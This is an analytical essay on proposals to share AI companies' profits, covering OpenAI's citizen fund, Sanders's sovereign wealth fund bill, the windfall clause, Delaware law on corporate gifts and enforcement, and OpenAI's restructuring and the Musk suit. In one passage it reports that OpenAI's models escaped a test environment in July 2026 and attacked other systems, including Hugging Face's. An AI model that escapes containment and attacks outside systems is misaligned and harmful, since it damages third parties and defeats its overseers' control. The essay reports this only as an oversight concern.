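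The fund would give a stake to "every citizen", although OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, about 96% of which lives outside the United States. Yelizarova notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already proposed in a 2021 essay that large companies give shares to a fund that would pay all US citizens every year.

OpenAI has also reportedly offered to donate between 1% and 5% of the company to start the fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes more than a year of talks with White House officials but no final agreement.

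In early June, President Donald Trump told reporters that he would meet AI companies about plans in which "pieces could be given to the American public". Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that Trump had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public a share of the AI companies.

At that valuation, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, every American would get about $6 a year, or little more than $1 if the stake were 1%. The gift would become important only if many other companies joined or OpenAI grew enormously.

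Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger transfer. On 18 June he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would put a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill would require companies to separate their AI operations from their other businesses and includes rules to stop them from moving abroad to avoid the tax.

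Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout could provide more than $1,000 to everyone in America. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of the country's roughly 340 million people. Divided among everyone in the world, the same sum would come to about $43 each.

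But the fund probably couldn't pay $1,000 at first. The bill wouldn't let it sell shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, and he acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. That is more than twice what NVIDIA and Microsoft together earn after tax.

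The bill would also transfer control. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a list supplied by Congress and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and could oppose decisions it thought would harm Americans. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares profits but leaves companies in charge of their AI. They also considered a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and give everyone in the world a vote, but thought it would be extremely expensive and that company boards would resist it. A tax paid in shares avoids the purchase price, but O'Keefe and colleagues warn that in the United States, a company could challenge a government acquisition as a taking of property that requires compensation.

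None of these plans has a clear path to becoming law. In late October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips still described OpenAI's fund as a proposal. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) drew more than 400 responses before the company stopped taking submissions in June. When Sanders introduced his bill, Roll Call reported that it looked unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, he will have to introduce it again. Sanders told NPR in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the idea when they met.

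Sanders's argument for the bill also applies outside the United States. He says AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and on the creative work of tens of millions of people. Yelizarova uses almost the same argument to support a global dividend. If people have a claim on AI profits because companies trained their systems on human writing and art, a novelist in Lagos has as good a claim as one in Vermont. The better case for paying only Americans is that Congress answers to American voters and can tax American companies. That explains why the money would stay in one country, but it doesn't show that people elsewhere deserve none of it.

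### Taxes and elected governments, or a global pledge

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also looks mainly to governments. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, many people would probably need long-term income support. He suggested that governments could pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on investment gains.

Taxes have large practical advantages over pledges. They apply to every company within a government's reach, whereas a pledge binds only the companies that sign it, and the largest AI profits of 2026 went to companies that have made no such pledge. Governments also already have ways to identify their citizens and pay them pensions or benefits. Voters who dislike how a government spends the money can vote it out, which they can't do with a foundation's board.

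O'Keefe and colleagues support taxes but give several reasons to want a pledge as well. A company may resist a pledge less than a tax, because donating earns it more goodwill than paying taxes. An early pledge also takes effect before the company is rich enough to lobby against a tax, though the company might still fight enforcement.

The strongest argument for corporate pledges is still that they can send money abroad, whereas a host state would spend most of its tax revenue at home. Yelizarova cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which only $1.7 trillion (about 11%) would go to the Global South outside China.

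O'Keefe and colleagues add that a global distributor can still pay a government that would spend the money better than a charity. This is a good answer to the complaint that private charity is inefficient, but not to the complaint about legitimacy, because somebody unelected would still have to decide which governments deserved the money.

Corporate taxes and the windfall clause can also burden people other than the few who become extremely rich. Economists find that corporate taxes fall partly on workers and on shareholders of modest means, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that their clause has the same flaw.

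The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* criticises waiting for a windfall. It argues for "predistribution", which means giving people the opportunity to benefit from AI from the start so that wealth concentrates less. There would then be less to redistribute, and a small group of trustees would have less power. This is a good reason to spread ownership and access early, but doing so doesn't help if one company pulls far ahead anyway, which is the situation the windfall clause was written for.

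The approaches can be combined. Yelizarova suggests that governments could tax AI profits and send part of the revenue to an international fund. She expects this to be hard to coordinate but thinks an economic crisis could change governments' minds, as one did before the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, where 44 nations agreed to create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

### When a tax should replace a pledge

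A company that owes both a large new tax and a windfall payment could have no reason to earn more. In the clause's top bracket, the company gives away half of each extra dollar of profit. If a government also taxed that profit at 50% without allowing a deduction for the donation, the company would keep none of it.

O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommend letting an appropriate tax replace some or all of a company's windfall payment. A well-designed global tax with broad legitimacy would qualify, but a badly planned national tax shouldn't replace a global clause that works well. They doubt that anyone could define in advance which taxes qualify, so they suggest letting the company ask an independent global body to decide once the tax exists.

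That body would have to be wary of such requests, because a company will ask for relief only when it expects to save money. It would also need to consider who receives the tax revenue. Suppose a $488 billion windfall payment is to be divided equally among everyone in the world, with about $468 billion going to people outside the United States. Suppose the United States then imposes a $300 billion tax on the company's AI profits and spends the revenue at home. If the body reduced the windfall payment by the full $300 billion, people in other countries would lose about $288 billion, and the company would pay no more in total than before the tax.

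A fairer rule would give the company credit only for tax revenue that reaches the people the pledge was meant to help. In this example, Americans' share of the windfall payment is about $20 billion, so the company could deduct at most that much for a tax that the United States spends entirely on Americans. It would then pay $768 billion in total, still less than a sixth of its $5 trillion profit. If the United States sent half of the tax revenue abroad, the company could also deduct that half. The rule would therefore give the company a reason to lobby the United States to share the tax revenue with the rest of the world.

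## Whether a company may lawfully sign and is then bound

Nobody can rely on a company's pledge unless its directors may lawfully promise shareholders' money to other people and a court would enforce the promise if the company changed its mind. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a windfall clause would meet both conditions. Their analysis mostly concerns Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state.

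### What a Delaware company may give away

The Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers* allows every corporation to make donations "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes". But directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, so they must use this power in the company's interest. A shareholder who thinks a gift breaches those duties can sue.

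Such suits rarely succeed, because under the business judgment rule a court upholds an ordinary business decision if the directors had no personal stake in it, informed themselves properly and rationally believed it would serve the company. The benefit to the company can be as vague as public goodwill.

A gift must also be reasonable in size. In a 1969 dispute over a donation to a foundation that the majority stockholder controlled, Delaware's Court of Chancery used the federal tax code as a guide, according to Lexplug's *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson*. Under that code, a company can deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income each year.

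Judges have applied this guide loosely. In 1989 the oil company Occidental Petroleum told shareholders it would support an art museum named after its chairman, Armand Hammer. It planned to spend about $50 million on construction and give the museum a 30-year rent-free lease, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Sullivan v. Hammer*. Some shareholders sued and settled, but others objected to the settlement. The parties' estimates of the gift ranged from 7% to 17% of Occidental's net income. The Court of Chancery approved the settlement without choosing between these figures, and called the gift "within the range of reasonableness". The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the approval in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991).

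*Kahn v. Sullivan* is a weaker precedent than a victory at trial, because the judges were deciding whether to approve a settlement. Occidental's board had also hired two law firms and consulted the company's accountants, then sent the proposal to a committee of eight independent directors, according to Quimbee's *Kahn v. Sullivan*. A company considering a windfall clause should prepare as carefully. It should also ensure that none of its directors are employed by the organization distributing the money, because Delaware courts have held that a manager employed by a nonprofit is not independent of that nonprofit's major donors. O'Keefe and colleagues found only a handful of modern challenges to corporate gifts in the United States, and none had succeeded.

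Under the 2020 brackets, a company would owe less than 10% of its profits, and so stay within the 10% guide, until those profits reached about 1.9% of gross world product (GWP), or $2.3 trillion a year at present. Above that level, it would need a special argument for the size of its payments. Its other donations would also count toward the 10%, so it could need that argument at a lower level of profit.

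### Judging the promise on the day of signing

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost when the company signs, even if the eventual payment far exceeds 10% of income. Directors have to take risks, and some sensible risks turn out badly. If judges relied on hindsight, directors would become too cautious and shareholders would lose money.

A 2007 case concerned Tyson Foods, a meat company that had promised a consultant that his wife would receive benefits after his death. The Court of Chancery said that the risk Tyson took on when it made the promise mattered, not what the benefits eventually cost.

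They also compare the clause to stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005, when investors valued Facebook at about $100 million, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options to buy shares at six cents each. He gained more than $5.3 billion before tax when he used them in 2012 and 2013. Facebook could not have justified paying him that much in 2005, but the options were worth very little when it issued them.

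The comparison with stock options works for timing but less well for purpose. Options pay employees for work and reward them for raising the share price, whereas a distributor neither works for the company nor raises its share price. The requirement that gifts be reasonable also doesn't apply to pay. Directors who sign a windfall clause would have to point to other benefits, such as goodwill or a lower risk that a government seizes the company's assets.

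The expected-cost argument's bigger weakness is that it depends on a windfall being unlikely. If the chance rises from 1% in about forty years to 10% in twenty, the expected cost in the 2020 example goes from about $1 billion to $80 billion. A shareholder suing a leading AI lab could quote the lab's own statements about how close AGI is.

The share price would also help the shareholder somewhat. If investors expect a 10% return, a company certain to earn 1% of GWP every year would be worth about $12 trillion, ignoring tax. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation could therefore reflect a one in eight chance of such profits starting now, or a higher chance of them starting later. It could also reflect steady profits of $150 billion a year and no chance of a windfall. So the valuation doesn't prove a windfall is likely, but directors who put the chance at 1% would have to explain why.

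O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors may sign only while the expected cost is low. They conclude that signing is evidence that the company does not expect a windfall soon, a point they meant to reassure companies that feared looking boastful. That signal would be awkward for a lab that is telling investors to expect a windfall soon.

None of this makes it unlawful for a leading lab to sign. An expected cost of $80 billion is about 5% of Anthropic's value at listing, similar in size to the shares it plans to put into its Public Benefit Fund. The company would pay large sums only in years when its shareholders were also becoming very rich. Independent, well-informed directors could probably defend signing, but they would have to justify a substantial cost, whereas directors in 2020 could have called the cost negligible.

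Signing early also limits the time for a challenge, because shareholders generally have three years from the signing to sue over a breach of directors' duties. In a case about a ten-year contract to charter ships, the Court of Chancery rejected the argument that each payment was a new wrong. A company that signed in December 2026 would be fairly safe from such suits after December 2029, although judges can make exceptions in unusual circumstances.

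### What public benefit status and a stockholder vote add

OpenAI and Anthropic have a better defence than the argument from expected cost because both are public benefit corporations (PBCs). The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. A decision involving this balance satisfies the directors' duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

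The Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties in July 2026 (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). MPower Financing, a student lender short of cash, had accepted financing that would raise two existing investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors should have sought the best value for them, as directors of an ordinary company must when they sell control. The judge dismissed the suit, holding that a PBC's directors have to balance all three interests and that the statute protected this decision because an informed, independent committee had made it. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that PBC boards should have "significant protection and flexibility".

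A company's legal form matters for a pledge because directors of an ordinary company may help outsiders only as a way of benefiting stockholders in the long run, while directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can give money away to help the public. This is especially useful to a company with no profits, which cannot justify a gift as being within 10% of its taxable income. Anthropic could hardly justify giving away $75 billion of shares on that basis.

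But the MPower ruling doesn't settle the matter. It concerned a loan, and the stockholders complained only about their own financial interests, so the judge didn't have to decide whether the directors had struck the right balance. A court could still block a gift that no sensible person would approve. The statute also gives the public no claim, because directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Some of the companies with the largest AI profits, such as NVIDIA, are ordinary corporations that would have to rely on the older law.

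A stockholder vote adds protection mainly when somebody has a conflict of interest. As Greco and Guarnera explain, Delaware law generally protects a conflicted deal that disinterested directors or stockholders have approved in good faith. If Anthropic's founders were to be paid for running the distributor, their 50.1% of the vote could authorise the pledge but would not count as disinterested approval. A vote also doesn't create an obligation to outsiders. Stockholders who approve a programme can later approve its cancellation, unless the company has signed a contract in the meantime.

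### Chinese company law

O'Keefe and colleagues found no obvious legal barrier to signing in China, but stressed that none of them was an expert on Chinese law. The Company Law then in force required companies to "bear social responsibilities", though courts could not enforce this. Companies could also deduct donations of up to 12% of their profits and carry any excess forward. China has since revised the Company Law, so a Chinese signatory would need a new analysis. Several of China's largest technology companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, have parent companies in the Cayman Islands, where directors' duties appear broadly similar to those in Delaware.

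### Turning the pledge into a contract

Once the directors have authority to sign, whether anyone can enforce the company's promise depends on its wording, because a court has to be able to work out who owes what to whom. OpenAI promises in its Charter that AGI will benefit everyone, but a judge enforcing that as a promise of money would have to invent the amount, the date and the recipient. With a windfall function, the judge could look up the company's profits in its accounts and gross world product in World Bank data, then calculate the debt.

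A pledge that includes a number may still not be binding, because contract law doesn't normally treat a statement as a promise if the company making it is free not to act on it. Anthropic's plan for adding shares to its Fund has a formula, for example, but the board can decide against each addition. The Fund also belongs to Anthropic, so outsiders could not sue under a contract between the two unless it gave them that right.

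American courts normally enforce agreements in which each side gives or promises something in exchange, known as consideration. In return for the company's pledge, a distributor could agree to set up charitable programmes and publicise the company's donations. The two sides' contributions don't have to be equal in value, so modest duties could support a promise of hundreds of billions of dollars.

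If a court decided that the distributor had promised nothing in return, it could still enforce the pledge through promissory estoppel. This doctrine makes a promise binding when somebody has predictably relied on it and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. Section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, doesn't require charities to prove that they relied on a promise. In one of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five annual payments and dies after making two, and the donor's estate has to pay the rest.

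California and New York are stricter and still require the charity to have done something in return for the promise or in reliance on it. In 1890 New York's highest court refused to enforce a pledge to a Baptist church because the donor had died before the church acted on it. In a 1902 California case, a man had promised $2,000 to a streetcar company, which then spent about $1,500 on a franchise. The company won the full $2,000. O'Keefe and colleagues think a distributor could satisfy these courts by preparing to receive the money or by persuading other companies to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, so it would be wise to plan for the stricter rule.

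Even then, a court may award only what the charity spent in reliance on the promise. A charity that had spent $20 million on staff and offices might recover only that amount. O'Keefe and colleagues respond that courts often enforce the whole promise, as in the California case. But in that case the promise exceeded the spending by about $500. A judge would have far more reason to hesitate before awarding $488 billion to a charity that had spent $20 million.

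A genuine exchange is therefore safer than reliance alone. The company must still justify the size of the pledge, because a promise of billions in return for an annual report is mostly a gift.

### If a shareholder tries to stop the payment

A shareholder might wait to sue until years after the company signs, just before the first enormous payment. To get a permanent injunction in Delaware, the shareholder would have to prove that the payment was unlawful, that it would cause irreparable harm, and that fairness favoured stopping it.

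O'Keefe and colleagues expect the challenge to fail on the first point, because a promise that was reasonable at signing doesn't become unlawful because it turns out to be expensive. They add that, if they are wrong, a financial loss is not usually irreparable, since a court can order the money repaid. But a 1964 Delaware decision treats any threatened breach of directors' duties as grounds for an injunction, so the outcome could depend on fairness.

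The distributor has a strong argument here because it is an outsider with a contract. In 2012, shareholders of El Paso, an energy company, asked the Court of Chancery to let the company seek better offers despite its merger agreement with Kinder Morgan. The judge thought the shareholders would probably prove that the deal was tainted, but he refused because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to the terms they wanted to impose on it.

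The protection is weaker for an outsider that took part in the wrongdoing. In a 1986 takeover fight over the cosmetics company Revlon, Delaware's courts blocked a friendly bidder's contract rights after finding that the bidder and the board had worked together to exclude a rival bidder. A distributor controlled by the company's own executives would therefore be easier to challenge than an independent one.

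O'Keefe and colleagues are too confident in saying flatly that a Delaware court would not block the payment. The outside parties in the cases they cite were mostly buyers in large commercial deals, whereas a distributor might have given very little in return for its rights. Still, the court can consider harm to the public, and blocking a payment meant for millions of people would cause a great deal of harm.

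### If the company refuses to pay

Once a company has earned windfall profits, the distributor's claim is fairly simple. If NVIDIA had signed the 2020 clause, it would owe about $1.1 billion based on its latest accounts, and a court could order it to pay. The case is harder when a company breaks the contract before it has earned a windfall, for instance by selling its most promising AI system to a company that never signed.

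John Bridge argues in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* that the distributor might then win almost nothing. Bridge was a law student at the time and shelved the project in 2023. He wrote about English law, but thought other common-law countries, including the United States, probably had similar problems.

English courts try to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. But they award damages only for losses that the parties could have expected when they signed, and they ignore chances that amount to "remote speculation". The distributor would have to persuade a judge that an unfinished AI system was going to earn more than 1% of gross world product. The company would have most of the evidence and an incentive to play down the system's prospects.

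The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. Bridge gives three reasons why a court might refuse:

- English courts do not make this order for a pure gift.
- A judge may decide that damages are good enough, because the clause is a promise to pay money.
- The court will not undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith.

The company might therefore do better by breaking the contract, which economists call efficient breach. Suppose it expects to owe $488 billion, thinks it has a 50% chance of avoiding payment and would spend $1 billion on lawyers. Refusing to pay then has an expected cost of $245 billion, about half the cost of paying. Bridge acknowledges that this leaves out the damage to the company's reputation. A company is also much less likely to avoid paying once its published accounts show the windfall.

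He gives an example of how a company could escape the clause through a sale. A majority shareholder privately believes that one unit of company A has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder makes A sell the unit to company B in return for B's shares, which A passes on to its shareholders. They still own part of the unit through B, which never signed the clause. To reverse the sale, the distributor would have to prove what the unit was worth at the time, that A had broken the contract knowingly or carelessly, and that B had acted in bad faith. English courts can undo sales intended to cheat creditors, but only if the seller received significantly less than the asset was worth.

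O'Keefe and colleagues argued that directors would refuse to sell such an asset for less than its full value. Bridge replies that a buyer such as a national government might care more about distant profits and offer more than the company thinks the asset is worth. He adds that managers and large shareholders are often short-sighted and might want to cash out.

His objection exposes a conflict in the original design. A company can defend signing by saying that a windfall is very unlikely, then later cite the same low probability to argue that its breach cost the distributor almost nothing. A board estimate of 1% would support both arguments. A PBC can avoid this conflict more easily because its directors can justify the pledge by its public benefit, without claiming that it is cheap.

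Judges are also less likely to dismiss the idea of a windfall now than when Bridge wrote, because investors value several AI companies at more than a trillion dollars. Lawsuits take years, and Bridge notes that a court may sometimes value the loss at a later date if the distributor first asks for specific performance. If the profits arrived during the case, the distributor would no longer have to prove a forecast.

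Bridge proposes several changes to the contract but doesn't think any of them is foolproof.

| Change to the contract | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of experts values the loss | The distributor doesn't have to convince a sceptical judge | The company will want sceptics on the panel and will know more than they do |
| Both sides agree that a windfall is not "remote speculation" | The company can't argue otherwise in court | A court may strike the term out as a penalty |
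| The distributor gives something in return | Specific performance becomes possible | A judge may still prefer damages |
| The contract names specific performance as the main remedy | A judge who is undecided may be more willing to order it | Judges don't let contracts dictate their orders |
| The company pays in a special class of shares | Money can't buy a substitute, so an order is more likely | The court still has to find that the company broke its promise |
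| The company regularly discloses its progress | A breach is easier to prove | Companies may reject the monitoring |

Cullen O'Keefe commented on a draft and suggested the agreed statement about remote speculation himself. Nobody seems to have published a full reply to Bridge since. Bridge's objection shows that a bare promise of cash is a poor design, though it doesn't defeat the clause. Payment in shares looks like the best of Bridge's changes, and it works better if an independent distributor receives the shares at signing, because nobody then has to ask a court to order their delivery.

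### Bankruptcy, merger and relocation

An AI lab with large debts could also go bankrupt, reorganise and become enormously profitable ten years later. In an American reorganisation, the judge can estimate the value of claims that depend on future events, and the company can then shed its old obligations. A claim to the windfall profits of a company that had just failed would look almost worthless, so the distributor could lose its rights in return for very little. If a payment was already overdue, the distributor would rank behind lenders with collateral but ahead of shareholders. A foundation that held shares instead would rank last, with the other shareholders.

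Other creditors could challenge the promise itself. Under the model statute that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, they can undo an obligation if the company received nothing of similar value in return and had too little left to run its business or pay its debts. They generally have four years to do so. A lab that borrows heavily to buy computing power should therefore sign while its finances are strong.

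In a full merger, the surviving company takes on the debts of both, so the clause continues. The clause is less secure if a buyer keeps the signatory as a subsidiary, because the buyer has promised nothing and could earn the windfall elsewhere in its group. The contract should forbid a sale unless the buyer also signs. PBC status also helps. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors have to seek the best price, which might come from a bidder who plans to avoid the clause. After the MPower ruling, a PBC's directors have much more freedom to choose a lower bid from a buyer who will honour the clause.

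Moving a company's legal home to another state or country doesn't normally cancel its contracts, but it can change the directors' duties and make the company's assets harder to reach. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend choosing courts with broad jurisdiction and a good record of enforcement, and making the company pay the distributor's legal fees. They also suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. Arbitration could also help, because more than 170 countries have agreed by treaty to enforce foreign arbitration awards.

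A distributor that owned shares could ask for stronger protection. Under the Delaware Code, a company may promise a stockholder that it will not take certain actions without that stockholder's consent. The distributor could use such a contract to require its approval before the company sold its main AI system, merged or reincorporated outside Delaware. These promises can't override the company's charter, so the company might have to amend the charter before signing.

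## Who can enforce a pledge when the company changes course

A court will enforce a pledge only if someone with standing, the legal right to sue, asks it to. The people a pledge is supposed to benefit usually don't have standing, so they depend on others who may gain little from a lawsuit.

### Who has standing

A distributor that has signed a contract has the clearest right to sue, because the company owes it the money. But that right is worth little if the company controls the distributor. For example, Anthropic owns its Public Benefit Fund, so the Fund's managers would have to sue their parent company.

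Shareholders can also sue, but most of them gain financially if the company drops a pledge, so they have more reason to challenge the pledge than to defend it. Some also have other business with the company. Zinner reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November 2026. Broadcom has no obvious reason to sue to make Anthropic give away more money.

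Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs) also lets stockholders sue directors for failing in their duty to balance profit against other interests. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's stock market listing therefore greatly reduced the stake needed to sue. At the listing price, 2% of the company was worth $30 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. OpenAI hasn't listed, so its stockholders still need 2%, or $17 billion of shares at a valuation of $850 billion.

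A charity or a foreign government could gain the right to sue Anthropic by buying $2 million of its shares. It would usually have to buy them before the company broke its promise, because Delaware normally requires a stockholder suing on a company's behalf to have owned stock when the company made the disputed decision. It would also struggle to win, because courts defer to informed, disinterested directors and might protect a board that considered the pledge carefully and then abandoned it.

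State attorneys general supervise charities, whose beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue for themselves. In OpenAI's case, Delaware's attorney general represents "all of humanity" as the beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This power covers only charitable assets, so it clearly reaches the OpenAI Foundation's shares but may not reach the shares in Anthropic's Fund until the Fund gives them to a charity.

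Donors can sometimes sue over the terms of their gifts, as Elon Musk did against OpenAI. Such suits rarely help enforce a corporate pledge, because the donor is normally the company that wants to abandon it.

Members of the public usually have no standing to sue. California's statute on self-dealing by a nonprofit's directors, for example, allows suits only by the attorney general, the nonprofit itself, its members, directors or officers, and anyone the attorney general permits to sue by granting "relator status". Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, asked for this status. The attorney general had not replied by March 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

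People abroad are in the weakest position. A nurse in Nairobi belongs to "all of humanity", but she can't vote for the official who represents her or sue if that official does nothing. Her government can't sue either unless it has a contract with the company or owns shares.

### What California and Delaware required of OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation tested how attorneys general use this power. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Pressure from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, helped persuade OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge.

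Jennings then spent months on the revised plan. She wanted the safety mission to come before profit and the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The fullest published version of those commitments is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

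Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who had criticised the reorganisation, checked OpenAI's compliance in September 2026.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | In force |
| Safety | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security, and a Foundation committee can halt model releases | The committee had formally requested two delays |
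| Separate boards | A second Foundation director leaves the company's board within a year | Nobody named |
| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs, free of charge | Terms secret, with no sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| Notice | California hears 21 days before the Foundation consents to a sale of control, a new mission, weaker Foundation rights or a move out of the state | No such change known |
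| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | First report not yet published |
| Sharing profits | No requirement | Not applicable |

No condition replaced the profit cap. Neither the California memorandum nor the list of commitments that Jennings published limits what investors can earn, sets a minimum amount for the Foundation to give away, or reserves any of its money for people outside the United States. The memorandum doesn't mention the Foundation's 26% stake or its warrant.

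Bonta relied on OpenAI's assurance that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. That test makes sense for an official whose job is to protect a charity's assets, but it compares what the nonprofit gave up and received at their 2025 values. A trade that was fair at those values could still leave the public with much less if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, because that is when the cap would have paid the most.

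The Foundation's free access to OpenAI's technology is the closest thing to a condition on sharing benefits, and one of the best-drafted parts of the memorandum. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement with the company about what the Foundation needs, and the company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. The same two rules could apply to a promise of money.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or create new shares that carry votes on directors, with some exceptions for acquisitions. The Foundation has no similar veto over new shares without such votes, so the company can dilute the Foundation's financial stake by issuing them.

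These rights come from special shares called Class N. (Anthropic's Class N stock, by contrast, is non-voting.) The Foundation keeps control only while it holds these shares, and its board can give them up. Most of that board's members also sit on the company's board. The memorandum requires these directors to attend annual training on their separate duties, which seems a weak remedy for a conflict involving hundreds of billions of dollars.

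Having a second director serve only on the OpenAI Foundation's board was supposed to help, and the deadline for that move was 28 October 2026. OpenAI's page on its structure lists eleven Foundation directors. It names only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, as serving solely on that board, and describes the second director's move as still to come.

### Whether the attorneys general got enough

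Jennings called the talks "a long and intensive negotiation" and said the commitments prioritized safety and directed OpenAI's resources to the public. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company, and without Jennings and Bonta that would probably have happened.

Critics doubted how much that control was worth. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) described the nonprofit as only "nominally in control", and experts and advocates told the outlet that the deal's details could revive worries about misuse of charitable tax exemptions. Not For Private Gain called the reorganisation a major loss for the public but considered the safety commitments valuable.

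A security failure in July 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to check those commitments. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked other computer systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to consider only the mission in safety matters. A firmer rating wasn't possible because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the safety committee had heard about earlier warning signs. Outsiders could check a promise about money more easily than one about directors' motives, but only if the company had to publish the figures.

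The attorneys general can find out more than the public can. The company's senior staff must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. His office can also hire experts to review major changes at the Foundation's expense. If OpenAI breaks the agreement, he can take the company to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

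Nobody can make him do so, however. He and OpenAI can also end the agreement whenever they both consent in writing, without asking the public or a judge. California also has an economic interest in keeping OpenAI in the state. The memorandum begins by praising OpenAI's contribution to the state's economy, and its first commitment is to keep both headquarters there. An official who wants OpenAI's jobs to stay in California may hesitate to sue on behalf of people in other countries.

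Such a conflict could arise over OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the US government a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't said whether its part would come from new shares or from existing ones, such as the Foundation's. If the Foundation supplied the shares, OpenAI would be using property it had already set aside for everyone to keep a promise to Americans. Jennings would have good grounds to object as the representative of all humanity, but objecting could be awkward for an elected American official.

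### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk tried, as a donor, to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. He gave the nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in California, and he added Microsoft as a defendant that November.

Musk's central claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI therefore had to use them for a specific charitable purpose. He said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. He also alleged fraud and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of knowingly helping OpenAI breach its duties.

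In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's conversion while the case continued. Musk had no signed agreement setting out the terms of his gifts, so he relied mainly on emails. In one, from September 2017, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the other founders committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Gonzalez Rogers called this evidence suggestive, but noted signs that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. She called it "a toss-up" whether he would prove that a trust existed.

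The judge still took the public interest seriously. She wrote that using the public's money to turn a charity into a business does serious and irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial. But she dismissed the self-dealing claim because Musk and Zilis were no longer members of the nonprofit.

OpenAI (2025) asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to reject the trust claim without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust to enforce. She rejected both arguments in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026).

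On standing, Gonzalez Rogers explained that until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust, partly because attorneys general could not realistically police every charity. In a later case, a donor who had paid for a professorship in heart surgery could sue the University of California, Los Angeles, for failing to appoint somebody qualified. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk had a similar interest in how OpenAI used his money.

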